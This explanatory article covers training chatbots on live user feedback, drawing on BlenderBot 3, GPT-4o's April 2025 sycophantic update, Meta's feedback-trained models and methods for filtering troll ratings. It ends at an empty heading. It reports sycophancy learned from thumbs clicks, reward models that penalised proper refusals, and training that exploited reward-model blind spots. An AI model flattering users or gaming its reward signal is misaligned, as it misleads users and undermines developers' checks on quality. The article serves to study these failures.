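# Training deployed chatbots on live user feedback: trolls, thumbs ratings and sycophancy

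## What does it mean to train a chatbot on its own users' feedback?

Training a chatbot on live user feedback means saving the public's conversations with it, along with any ratings of its replies, and using them to change how later versions reply. The feedback comes from organic users, who came for help with an essay or to pass the time and aren't paid to judge replies. The usual alternative is to pay crowdworkers or experts to judge replies under written instructions.

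Meta and OpenAI have described their attempts in some detail. Meta put a research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan to learn from the site's visitors, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports on the retrained successor, BlenderBot 3x. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

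### From a click to a changed model

A chatbot's language model writes a reply one fragment of text at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Training changes those probabilities. A reward signal is any score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and clicks thumbs-up on the answer, the developer can score that answer 1, score an answer with a thumbs-down 0, and train the model to give higher probability to answers like those scored 1.

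Users rate only some of the replies they see, but training produces many new replies that no person has read or rated. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict the score a new reply would get. It might give a cheerful birthday poem a high chance of a thumbs-up and a curt refusal a low one.

The arithmetic depends on the kind of judgement. For clicks, the reward model outputs a probability $p$ that the user will react, and training penalises it by $-\log p$ when the user did react and by $-\log(1-p)$ when the user did not. Paid raters more often compare two replies to the same conversation $x$. The reward model then gives each reply a number $r$, and training minimises

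$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. Equal scores amount to a prediction that the rater would pick either reply half the time. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen reply amounts to a prediction of about 88%, and the penalty shrinks accordingly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use both formulas for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all of which Meta owns.

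Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a model by trial and error. As OpenAI describes it, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with the reward signals, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. For example, if the model writes four answers to a question about treating a mild burn and the one that begins with cool running water scores highest, the adjustment makes similar answers more likely.

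The training procedure uses a score without the reason for it, so it reinforces anything that reliably raises the score. The most important example here is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them, by flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose someone shares a business plan that leaves out the rent. A sycophantic reply calls the plan brilliant, while an honest one mentions the rent. If praise gets more thumbs-up clicks than correction, reinforcement learning on those clicks will produce more praise.

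### The deployment loop

A developer who trains a chatbot on user feedback repeats a cycle, which Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail across 15 successive versions of a model. The developer first deploys a version, then logs its conversations and, if the product is popular, discards most of them. Nie and colleagues remove material that fails privacy and safety checks, then prune prompts that nearly duplicate one another. Finally, they rebalance the rest so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges.

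Users may then rate a reply with a click, or give implicit feedback, which is evidence in their behaviour of how satisfied they are. For Meta's social chatbots, trained annotators also read logged conversations or start their own. They pick the better of two replies, rewrite poor ones and mark needless refusals.

Some of these judgements would teach a model the wrong thing, and developers differ on how much to filter. Nie and colleagues drop comparisons in which the two replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model could otherwise learn that longer is better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), another Meta team, filtered less. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave in the Meta AI assistant. The model gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely leave that reaction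 on a refusal. Removing the examples that caused this with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept them and used a separate safety reward to offset the effect.

The developer can then fine-tune the model directly, which means training it further on a small, selected set of examples, here the replies that people rated well. Or the developer can first train a reward model and use it to select the examples. In a method called rejection sampling, the current models write several candidate replies to each logged prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. Nie and colleagues do this and then use reinforcement learning.

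Developers test a new version of a chatbot in two stages. In offline evaluation, they run it on fixed prompts before releasing it to any users. In an A/B test, they then give it to some users and compare their behaviour with that of users on the old version. Meta's team typically assigns about 10% of traffic to each version and checks the result after a week.

The two stages can give conflicting results. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But the win rate was only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now aim to keep the win rate on user traffic below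 65%. A version that passes is released to all users, and the next round starts with its conversations.

### Batches and live updates

A chatbot that learns from its users usually doesn't change while people talk to it. A footnote to the word "continually" in the title of the BlenderBot 3 report explains that training happens in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". A user's correction therefore had no immediate effect on what BlenderBot 3 told other people, though it might shape a later release. BlenderBot 3 did store facts about the person it was talking to, as ChatGPT's memory feature does, but this kind of memory is text added to the model's input. It doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that all users share.

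Some developers use very short batches. Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from people's use of its Composer model and turns them into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, in a similar way, using programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to the company.

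A fast training cycle keeps the data relevant to the model now in use, rather than an older one with different faults. Nie and colleagues rebuild part of their training data from recent traffic for the same reason. But a fast cycle also leaves less time for anyone to check what users sent before the model learns from it. Cursor still runs a test at the end of each cycle. If a chatbot updated after every message, its developers would have no chance to filter the data or test the model between updates.

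### Three uses of the same click

A thumbs-down can serve as a bug report, prompting someone to open the conversation and look for the fault. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and BlenderBot 3's website also asked users for the reason. It hardly matters here whether the user is typical, since even an eccentric user's complaint can expose a real defect.

Companies can also use clicks to decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings in its A/B tests, alongside side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users are assigned to versions at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of harsh and generous raters, and a difference in their ratings can be attributed to the model. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the model is better, however. Han and colleagues found that they could forecast the results of such tests.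 Across ten versions of Meta's model, the average score from their reward model on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They propose using that score, along with other checks, to decide whether to block a release.

The third use is as a training reward. Users' biases do the most damage here because training pushes the model toward whatever earns the click. Han and colleagues trained versions of a model with different weights on Love reactions. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more of them than the baseline, but its offline scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The 28% increase shows that the training worked as designed, but it is poor evidence that the replies got better, because the model was trained to earn that kind of click. A developer who both trains and tests on user approval loses an independent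 check on quality. GPT-4o's April update also did well with the users who tried it in A/B tests.

### Why developers want organic feedback anyway

Hiring people to write and judge conversations is expensive, and Shuster and colleagues doubted that it could grow to the size they wanted. Their second objection seems stronger. Crowdworkers' instructions largely determine what they talk about, which may have little to do with what the public wants from a chatbot, especially as those wants change. Xu and colleagues add a safety concern that a model trained only on crowdworkers' conversations may respond poorly to what real users type. Organic feedback reflects actual use, and it keeps arriving for as long as the product runs.

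The feedback is also very sparse. About 0.1% of the Meta AI assistant's messages receive a Love reaction (a heart), and BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-up to roughly 2% of its messages. Han and colleagues had to overrepresent replies with hearts to make them a tenth of the training set. They also labeled every reply without a heart as a 0, although the user may just be someone who never reacts to messages.

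Users choose whether and when to react. Heart reactions are concentrated in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often use them to say a warm goodbye. Someone who gets a correct answer about a tax form and closes the window probably leaves no feedback.

Organic users also don't answer to anyone for their feedback. An employer can give paid raters a definition of a good reply, compare their verdicts with other people's, and stop using raters who are careless. Xu and colleagues say that people using a chatbot for their own ends may care more about its answers than someone paid by the task, but still not enough to give useful feedback, and that some will be abusive.

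Teams at Meta have weighed user feedback against annotators' judgments differently. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' guidelines express the researchers' idea of quality, and that the goal should be to satisfy users. Even so, they gave Love reactions a weight of at most 0.3, compared with 0.7 for a helpfulness score and 0.3 for a safety score, both learned from expert annotators. Nie and colleagues, writing later about a product whose stated goal is engagement, made annotators' preferences the primary reward because user signals stayed noisy "despite extensive filtering". They used predictions of user behaviour only to help choose training examples, and they regard reinforcement learning on such signals as an open problem. Meta has a great deal of free user data, so the fact that it keeps paying annotators suggests that this data isn't good enough by itself.

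### Tay, and who answers for the teachers

Researchers who worry about abusive users tend to cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn how people talk. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The usual explanation, given in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, is that users fed Tay hate speech until it produced hate speech unprompted. But the same article reports that many of the worst posts came from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay echoed what a user had typed, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability", which fits either explanation. Tay is therefore good evidence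 that strangers will attack a public chatbot, but weaker evidence that a chatbot learned from the attack.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argue that its developers carry "an additional burden of care". Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so somebody understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause, but learning software keeps changing, and its developers cannot be confident about what it will do. Wolf and colleagues say developers should therefore expect to be surprised, and cannot plead ignorance afterwards. Tay had no means of judging the credibility of the people who talked to it. The paper calls for a controlled learning environment with volunteers, close human monitoring, and something like the review boards that oversee university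 research on people. It also holds that users who train such a system share the responsibility.

Training in batches meets part of this objection, because the model stays fixed between releases and the developer can test each one. It also makes the developer's responsibility harder to deny, since a company that logs, selects and filters conversations before training has chosen which users its model learns from, even if it chose badly. With BlenderBot 3, Meta had to work out which users were teaching the chatbot in good faith, because some were trying to make it misbehave. GPT-4o raises a different problem. Users can sincerely give a thumbs-up to an answer that is wrong or bad for them, so it is unclear what their approval measures.

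## How did BlenderBot 3 collect feedback, and how reliable was it?

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States through a public website. The main version had 175 billion parameters, or weights, and Meta also ran a version with 3 billion. Both could search the web and chat in English about almost anything, and the team planned to retrain them in batches.

Before chatting, visitors had to confirm that they were over 18, acknowledge that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. The terms they accepted also allowed Meta to release selected conversations to researchers after removing identifying details. On the chat page, users could untick a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* quotes a launch report that users would have to opt in,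 but Shuster and colleagues describe an opt-out box. Few people change a default setting, so Meta probably collected more conversations than it would have with an empty box, including some from people who never thought about whether to share them.

### What a click recorded

Every message from the bot had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons beside it. Clicking thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: "Off Topic / Ignoring me", "Nonsensical / Incorrect", "Rude / Inappropriate", "Looks like Spam / Ads" and "Other". The bot then gave a templated apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better. For example, a user who asked how long hamsters live and got a remark about yoga could click "Off Topic" and then type that they wanted a number of years. These written answers are valuable because they show what a good reply would have contained, but Xu and colleagues left them out when they trained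 BlenderBot 3x and used only the clicks and the reasons.

The menu's "Nonsensical / Incorrect" option covers both gibberish and fluent falsehoods, which need different remedies. The "Off Topic / Ignoring me" option has a less obvious problem, caused by the site's safety system.

A safety classifier (a model that labels text safe or unsafe) and a list of forbidden keywords were used to check each reply before it appeared. If either check flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject. The same checks ran on users' messages, so a person whose message was flagged, rightly or wrongly, got a reply that ignored it. The bot had prepared answers for self-harm and medical topics such as covid. In Meta's launch post, Shuster and colleagues concede that avoiding sensitive topics can make replies seem off topic. Some of the "Off Topic" clicks were therefore presumably complaints about the safety system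 working as intended, and a developer who trained on them without checking would penalise the model for avoiding those topics.

Few people clicked at all, and a small study by members of the BlenderBot team suggests one reason. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people chat with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then complete a questionnaire and an interview. The participants seemed willing to help AI research by giving feedback, with an average score of 4 out of 5, but they had to interrupt the conversation to rate a message. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," and added that any evaluation would have to wait until afterwards. Participants were paid $100 and were expected to notice the interface, so ordinary visitors probably felt even less urge to click.

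A developer could ask users for more detailed feedback, but Shuster and colleagues worry that this would put people off using the chatbot and so yield less data.

### The first sample

Meta ran a small advertising campaign to attract BlenderBot 3's first users. They liked 3.41% of 15,088 messages from the small model and 4.0% of 9,197 messages from the large one. They disliked about 3.2% and 3.0% respectively, based on adding up the rates for each reason for dislike. The two models were online at different times, so these figures don't reliably show which was better.

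In Meta's launch announcement, Shuster and colleagues reported that users had flagged "only 0.16%" of the bot's responses as rude or inappropriate, which is about 15 messages from the large model. This is a percentage of all messages, but users rated only about 7% of them, so it leaves out any offensive reply that users didn't flag.

To check the users' ratings, Meta had three crowdworkers label each message in a random sample of rated messages from the small model's conversations. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Dislikes therefore look somewhat more reliable, but both figures depend on how the team combined the three labels. It counted a message as disliked if any of the three crowdworkers disliked it, so all three had to agree with a user's like to confirm it, while one was enough to confirm a dislike.

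A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose each crowdworker independently dislikes a message with probability $q$. The chance that the message gets a dislike label is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-q)^3 \quad\text{or}\quad P_{\text{majority}} = 3q^2(1-q)+q^3,$$

depending on whether one dislike is enough or two are required. Among messages that users had liked, 30% got a dislike label under the any-of-three rule, which corresponds to $q \approx 0.11$. A majority vote would have given that label to only 3.5% of them, so agreement with likes would have been about 96%. Among messages that users had disliked, the same calculation gives $q \approx 0.41$, and agreement would have fallen from 79% to about 36%. Real crowdworkers aren't independent, because a clumsy reply tends to put off all three, so the true shifts would be smaller. Their direction is certain, though, since two dislikes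 are always harder to get than one.

Crowdworkers also judged users' messages, this time by majority vote. They rated 31% of the messages bad and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate, which makes about 13% of all user messages rude or inappropriate. The small model's bad messages were mostly off topic, and the crowdworkers found none of them rude. People who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, and Meta's filters for hostile users rely on this pattern.

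### The launch and its critics

Meta's announcement had warned that the bot could still make rude or offensive comments, and users found many over the first weekend. Fortune (2022) described screenshots from the journalist Jeff Horwitz, including one in which the bot appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the bot had also denied Donald Trump's defeat in the 2020 election and claimed to be a plumber. It called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "great and a very smart man" to one user and "too creepy and manipulative" to another. It told the BBC that his company "exploits people for money and he doesn't care", according to Geo News (2022).

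Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August in a note at the top of Shuster and colleagues' launch post. She called the offensive responses painful to see but argued that public demonstrations like this were important for building robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback. Users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. A Meta spokesperson said that every user had agreed not to trigger offensive statements intentionally.

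The screenshots and the percentages are compatible, because 0.11% of 260,000 is nearly 300 messages, more than enough for a weekend of bad headlines. But users evidently don't report most offensive messages, so the percentage understates how often the bot was offensive. Crowdworkers who later judged a sample of the bot's messages for Xu and colleagues called 1.1% of them inappropriate, about ten times the 0.10% that users had flagged over the same period.

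Meyer thought Meta's defence was fair enough for a prototype, but he objected that a demonstration open only to Americans could give later versions an American bias. He noted that the restriction also spared Meta some trouble with countries such as Germany, where people can be prosecuted for Holocaust denial.

The publicity may also have changed who was giving feedback. Xu and colleagues recall that users who came through the early advertisements were much less adversarial, set off the safety classifier less often and rarely brought up divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, many conversations were about those subjects. But crowdworkers judged about 13% of human messages in the first sample to be rude or inappropriate, compared with 10.3% in the later data. The comparison is loose because the later crowdworkers chose from a longer list of faults, but it suggests that some users were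 already hostile before the publicity.

### Standard and adversarial conversations

The later data set covers 227,637 conversations between the launch and 17 November 2022, all from people who had left data sharing on. It has about 2.5 million human messages and 2.8 million from the bot. About 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations had at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages in these conversations and disliked about 2.2%. Xu and colleagues also give a like rate of 2.6%, which matches their figure for the better-behaved conversations alone. They count over 353,000 conversations in the full public release, which runs past November and includes more than 155,000 pieces of feedback.

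To separate ordinary users from hostile ones, Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the site's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. This put 60,128 conversations, or 26%, in the adversarial group.

They describe the split as "relatively arbitrary", and it depends on both conversation length and the chosen threshold. A single flag makes a conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial, while a conversation of average length (about 23 messages) needs two. Lowering the threshold to 2% makes 42% of conversations adversarial, and lowering it to 1% makes 47% adversarial. Long conversations are also more likely to contain a stray flag. At the 1% threshold, adversarial conversations average 31 messages and standard ones about 16, so the label partly measures conversation length.

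The classifier was unreliable on messages from BlenderBot 3's own deployment. Its F1 score for unsafe messages was 51 out of 100 there, compared with 80 to 94 on four public test sets. A high F1 score means that a classifier catches most unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. The deployment score was low partly because the classifier had already missed the bot's unsafe replies in that test once. Even so, some hostile users must have ended up in the standard group, and some harmless ones in the adversarial group.

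Crowdworkers still found a large difference between the groups. By majority vote, they rated 75.4% of human messages good in standard conversations and only 45.5% in adversarial ones. The bot's messages differed less, at 85.5% and 77.2%. Some of the gap in human messages follows from the definition, because conversations selected for unsafe messages will contain more of them. Crowdworkers judged 23% of human messages inappropriate in the adversarial group and 4.8% in the standard group. But users in the adversarial group also strayed off topic, wrote nonsense and ignored the bot's last message more often. The gap also appears at the 1% threshold, where 80.7% of human messages were rated good in standard conversations and 55.2% in adversarial ones.

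Crowdworkers judged the users as conversational partners, and the most common fault they found was ignoring the bot's last message, which accounted for 10.7% of all human messages. But a user who drops a dull subject and asks about something else has done nothing wrong, so these figures don't show that BlenderBot 3 was better at conversation than the public. The ratings matter mainly to a developer who wants the model to imitate what users type.

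Provocation explains many of the bot's inappropriate messages. Crowdworkers judged 0.59% of its messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. At those rates, adversarial conversations, which contained 29% of the bot's messages, accounted for about 62% of the inappropriate ones. The other 38% or so came in conversations that looked ordinary, so Meta couldn't blame all of the offensive replies on users who had broken their promise.

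### How far users and crowdworkers agreed

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge bot messages that users had already rated. The table shows the percentage that the crowdworkers called good.

| User's rating of the bot's message | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
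| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked for another reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Crowdworkers called 89.7% of liked messages good, but they also called 82.5% of unrated messages good, so a thumbs-up adds only about seven percentage points. A thumbs-down is far more informative. Crowdworkers thought about 51% of disliked messages were bad (weighting the reasons for dislikes by how often users chose them), compared with 17.5% of unrated ones.

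These figures also fit the earlier suspicion about the any-of-three rule. Under a majority vote, agreement with likes is about 90% instead of 70%, and agreement with dislikes is about 51% instead of 79%. The users and the mix of models had also changed, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference, but both figures moved in the direction expected from the change in rule.

A developer probably shouldn't discard half of the dislikes as mistakes, because the crowdworkers may be the ones who were wrong. They were reading a stranger's conversation and could only guess what that person had wanted. They agreed most with "off topic", which a reader can usually check from the transcript, and less with "nonsensical", the label that also covers incorrect answers. For example, a user who asks about their own town may spot a false reply that looks sensible to a crowdworker in another state.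 Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the general difficulty of judging conversation, and collecting votes from three crowdworkers doesn't remove that difficulty.

The most surprising figures in the table are those for adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that hostile talkers liked, compared with 76.6% of those they left unrated. If hostile talkers had clicked at random, the two figures would have been about the same, and if they had systematically rewarded bad behaviour, the first would have been lower. When hostile talkers marked a message as off topic, crowdworkers called it good only 35.6% of the time, slightly less often than for the same complaint in standard conversations. Many people who were insulting the bot or trying to trick it seem to have rated its replies sincerely, as Xu and colleagues also cautiously conclude.

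Some of the feedback also shows signs of insincerity. The gain from a like is smaller in adversarial conversations (about four points instead of seven), and crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with half of the messages that hostile talkers had marked as inappropriate. The averages could also hide a few users who always gave false feedback. But a developer who discarded all ratings from rude users would lose a lot of honest feedback, because people whose messages are unfit to imitate can still give useful ratings.

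## How can a learning chatbot tell helpful users from trolls?

Some people who were rude to BlenderBot 3 still rated its replies honestly, so Meta couldn't use politeness to judge whether feedback was reliable. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared algorithms for deciding which feedback to trust. They divided users into helpers, whose messages and feedback are in good faith, and trolls, whose messages or feedback are careless or malicious. The developer has to infer who belongs to which group from each person's messages and feedback. The team mainly proposed user-level filtering, in which the developer decides whether to trust an example partly from the same user's other examples.

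### A benchmark with planted trolls

It is hard to count how many trolls a filter catches, because the trolls in real feedback aren't identified. Ju and colleagues therefore built SafetyMix, a benchmark in which they planted the false labels themselves. It uses 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study, each with a trusted label of "safe" or "unsafe". About 10% are unsafe. Half of the messages are ordinary, and the other half are adversarial, meaning that crowdworkers wrote them to try to fool a classifier, for instance with an insult that contains no swear words.

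For each experiment, the team drew 200 messages for training and 24 for validation, which it used to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. It assigned the messages to simulated users, about ten each, and made half of the users trolls. It then trained a 128-million-parameter classifier on the mixture and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The reported error is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that labels every message safe has a reported error of 50% rather than 10%.

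The trolls come in six types.

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Standard troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Flipped 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Adversarial, safe and unsafe | Flipped 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
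| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

With standard trolls, half of the users flip 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all training labels are wrong. A lazy troll's random label is right half the time, so the share of wrong labels falls to about 20%. A gaslight troll never gives a true label, so the share rises to about half.

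More false labels don't always do more damage. A classifier trained without a filter had an error rate of 31% with standard trolls but only 21% with gaslight trolls, who gave more false labels. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is because gaslight trolls never mislabel a safe message. When half of the labels were false, with some safe messages labeled unsafe and some unsafe ones labeled safe, the classifier did no better than chance.

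Some real users behave like gaslight trolls. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation from an existing chat log in which a user praised a model for its answers to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round safety training. A developer who treated that praise as evidence of good answers would train the model to comply more readily with such prompts.

### Checking a label against other people's

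Suppose a troll marks "Nobody would miss you" as safe. A classifier trained on that label may learn to repeat it, which would make it useless for checking the label. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem with k-fold cross-checking. They split the training set into $k$ parts, or folds, and train $k$ classifiers, each on all but one fold. Each classifier then predicts the labels of the fold it wasn't trained on. If other users have labelled similar messages honestly, the prediction for this message will be "unsafe", which contradicts the troll's label. Their released code uses three folds.

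When the predicted label contradicts the user's, the developer can either replace the user's label with the predicted one (per-example flipping) or delete the message from the training set (per-example removal). Flipping keeps more data, but it turns a correct label into a false one whenever the prediction is wrong. The validation messages may have false labels too, so the developer trains another classifier on the cleaned training set, uses it to clean the validation set in the same way, and then trains the final classifier on the cleaned data.

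A third method, soft bootstrapping, comes from earlier research on noisy labels and needs no folds. It keeps every message but weakens labels that the classifier finds unlikely. Ordinary training pushes the classifier all the way towards the user's label. Soft bootstrapping pushes it towards a mixture of that label and its own current prediction, by minimising

$$-\sum_k \big[\beta t_k + (1-\beta) q_k\big] \log q_k,$$

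where $t_k$ is 1 for the label the user chose and 0 for the other, $q_k$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to label $k$, and $\beta$ sets how far to trust users. If a user marks a message unsafe, the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.8, the target for "unsafe" is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ instead of 1.

### Adding the user's record

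A single contradiction is weak evidence of bad faith because the classifier makes mistakes too. A simple calculation shows how much stronger the evidence becomes over several messages. Suppose the cross-checking classifier is right 80% of the time. It will contradict 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a standard troll's ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). If trolls and helpers are equally common, one contradiction makes the user 3.4 times as likely to be a troll as a helper. Seven contradictions in ten labels raise that to

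$$\left(\frac{0.68}{0.20}\right)^{7} \left(\frac{0.32}{0.80}\right)^{3} \approx 336.$$

The real figure would be lower because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar messages. Ten labels together should still be much more informative than any one of them.

Ju and colleagues use this record in three ways. Per-user removal deletes everything from a user if the cross-checking classifiers contradict more than a threshold share $\theta$ of that user's labels. With a threshold of one half, a user with six contradictions in ten labels loses all ten. This can discard correct labels from what the team calls a part-time troll, who mislabels only some messages. Per-user plus example removal allows a more lenient threshold. It deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes only the messages with contradicted labels from the remaining users.

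The last method, soft per-user robust removal (PURR), never deletes a whole user as such. It first gives each message a trust value

$$f = yp + (1-y)(1-p),$$

where $y$ is the user's label, written as 0 or 1, and $p$ is the probability that the cross-checking classifier gives to label 1. This makes $f$ the probability that the classifier gives to whichever label the user chose. PURR then combines it with the average trust value of the same user's other messages, $\bar f_{\text{others}}$:

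$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{others}}.$$

If the score falls below a threshold, PURR deletes the message. Suppose a message has label 1 and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4, so $f = 0.4$, and both $\alpha$ and the threshold are 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the score is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$ and the message stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and PURR deletes the message. A check on the message alone would delete it in both cases.

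Anyone who reimplements PURR should follow the formula rather than the paper's discussion of $\alpha$. Ju and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0$ turns PURR into the per-example method, but in their formula $\alpha = 1$ does that, and $\alpha = 0$ makes the score depend only on the user's other messages. The mistake may be only in the wording.

### Which filters worked

The table gives the final classifier's error rate in each setting. "Perfect removal" deletes exactly the false labels, which is possible only because the team planted them.

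| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
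| Per-user plus example removal | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best. Their results support this for per-user plus example removal, which cut the error with standard trolls from 31% to 12%, compared with 19% for per-example removal and 8% for perfect removal. This combined method also roughly halved the error with safe and unsafe trolls, where per-example removal barely helped.

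User-based methods don't always work better than checking each message separately. With standard trolls, per-user removal alone did worse, leaving an error of 23%. A standard troll labels a fifth of messages correctly, and this method discards those labels along with the rest. A user's record seems useful mainly when combined with a check on each message.

Even the best filter discarded much of the honest feedback. With standard trolls, per-user plus example removal found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. If 80 of the 200 labels were false, it removed about 66 of them, along with about 57 of the 120 honest ones. PURR removed more false labels (about 76), but also about 70 honest ones. Losing half of the honest labels is a problem when there are only 120. A popular chatbot with millions of ratings would probably still have enough, as long as the lost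 ratings resembled the ones it kept.

With gaslight trolls, no filter improved on ordinary training. Soft bootstrapping matched its 21% error, and all the others did worse. The helpers here write only ordinary messages, so the training set contains many veiled insults marked safe and, as Ju and colleagues point out, no adversarial messages with correct labels. A classifier trained on such data presumably learns that veiled insults are safe and then contradicts helpers who mark ordinary insults as unsafe. The detection figures fit this explanation. Only 29% of the labels deleted by per-example removal were false, compared with about half of all labels, so the filter deleted helpers' labels more often than random deletion would have.

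With gaslight trolls, per-user removal found 63% of the false labels and deleted no honest ones, which should have helped, yet it produced the highest error in the table, 38%. The 24 validation messages also contain false labels, which may explain the result, but Ju and colleagues don't discuss it.

### The test on real conversations

The team also tried PURR on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers read each message in context and answered "Is the last message a good response?", and the majority answer was used. Crowdworkers had to pass a qualifying test, and the team dropped the work of anyone who later failed on a conversation with a known answer.

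There were no user labels to cross-check here, so Ju and colleagues used an existing safety classifier's score for each message as $f$, then averaged the scores of the user's other messages as before. For several values of $\alpha$, this identified bad messages more accurately than the classifier's score for each message alone. A borderline remark is more likely to be bad if the same person has been abusive elsewhere in the conversation.

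This supports the claim that troublesome users are repeat offenders, but the test used only what people typed, not thumbs ratings, so it can't show whether PURR finds people who rate replies dishonestly. The team also didn't train a chatbot on the filtered messages. Xu and colleagues worked on dishonest ratings when they trained a reward model on BlenderBot 3's thumbs data and looked for ways to keep adversarial feedback out of it.

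### Honest people whom the filters would remove

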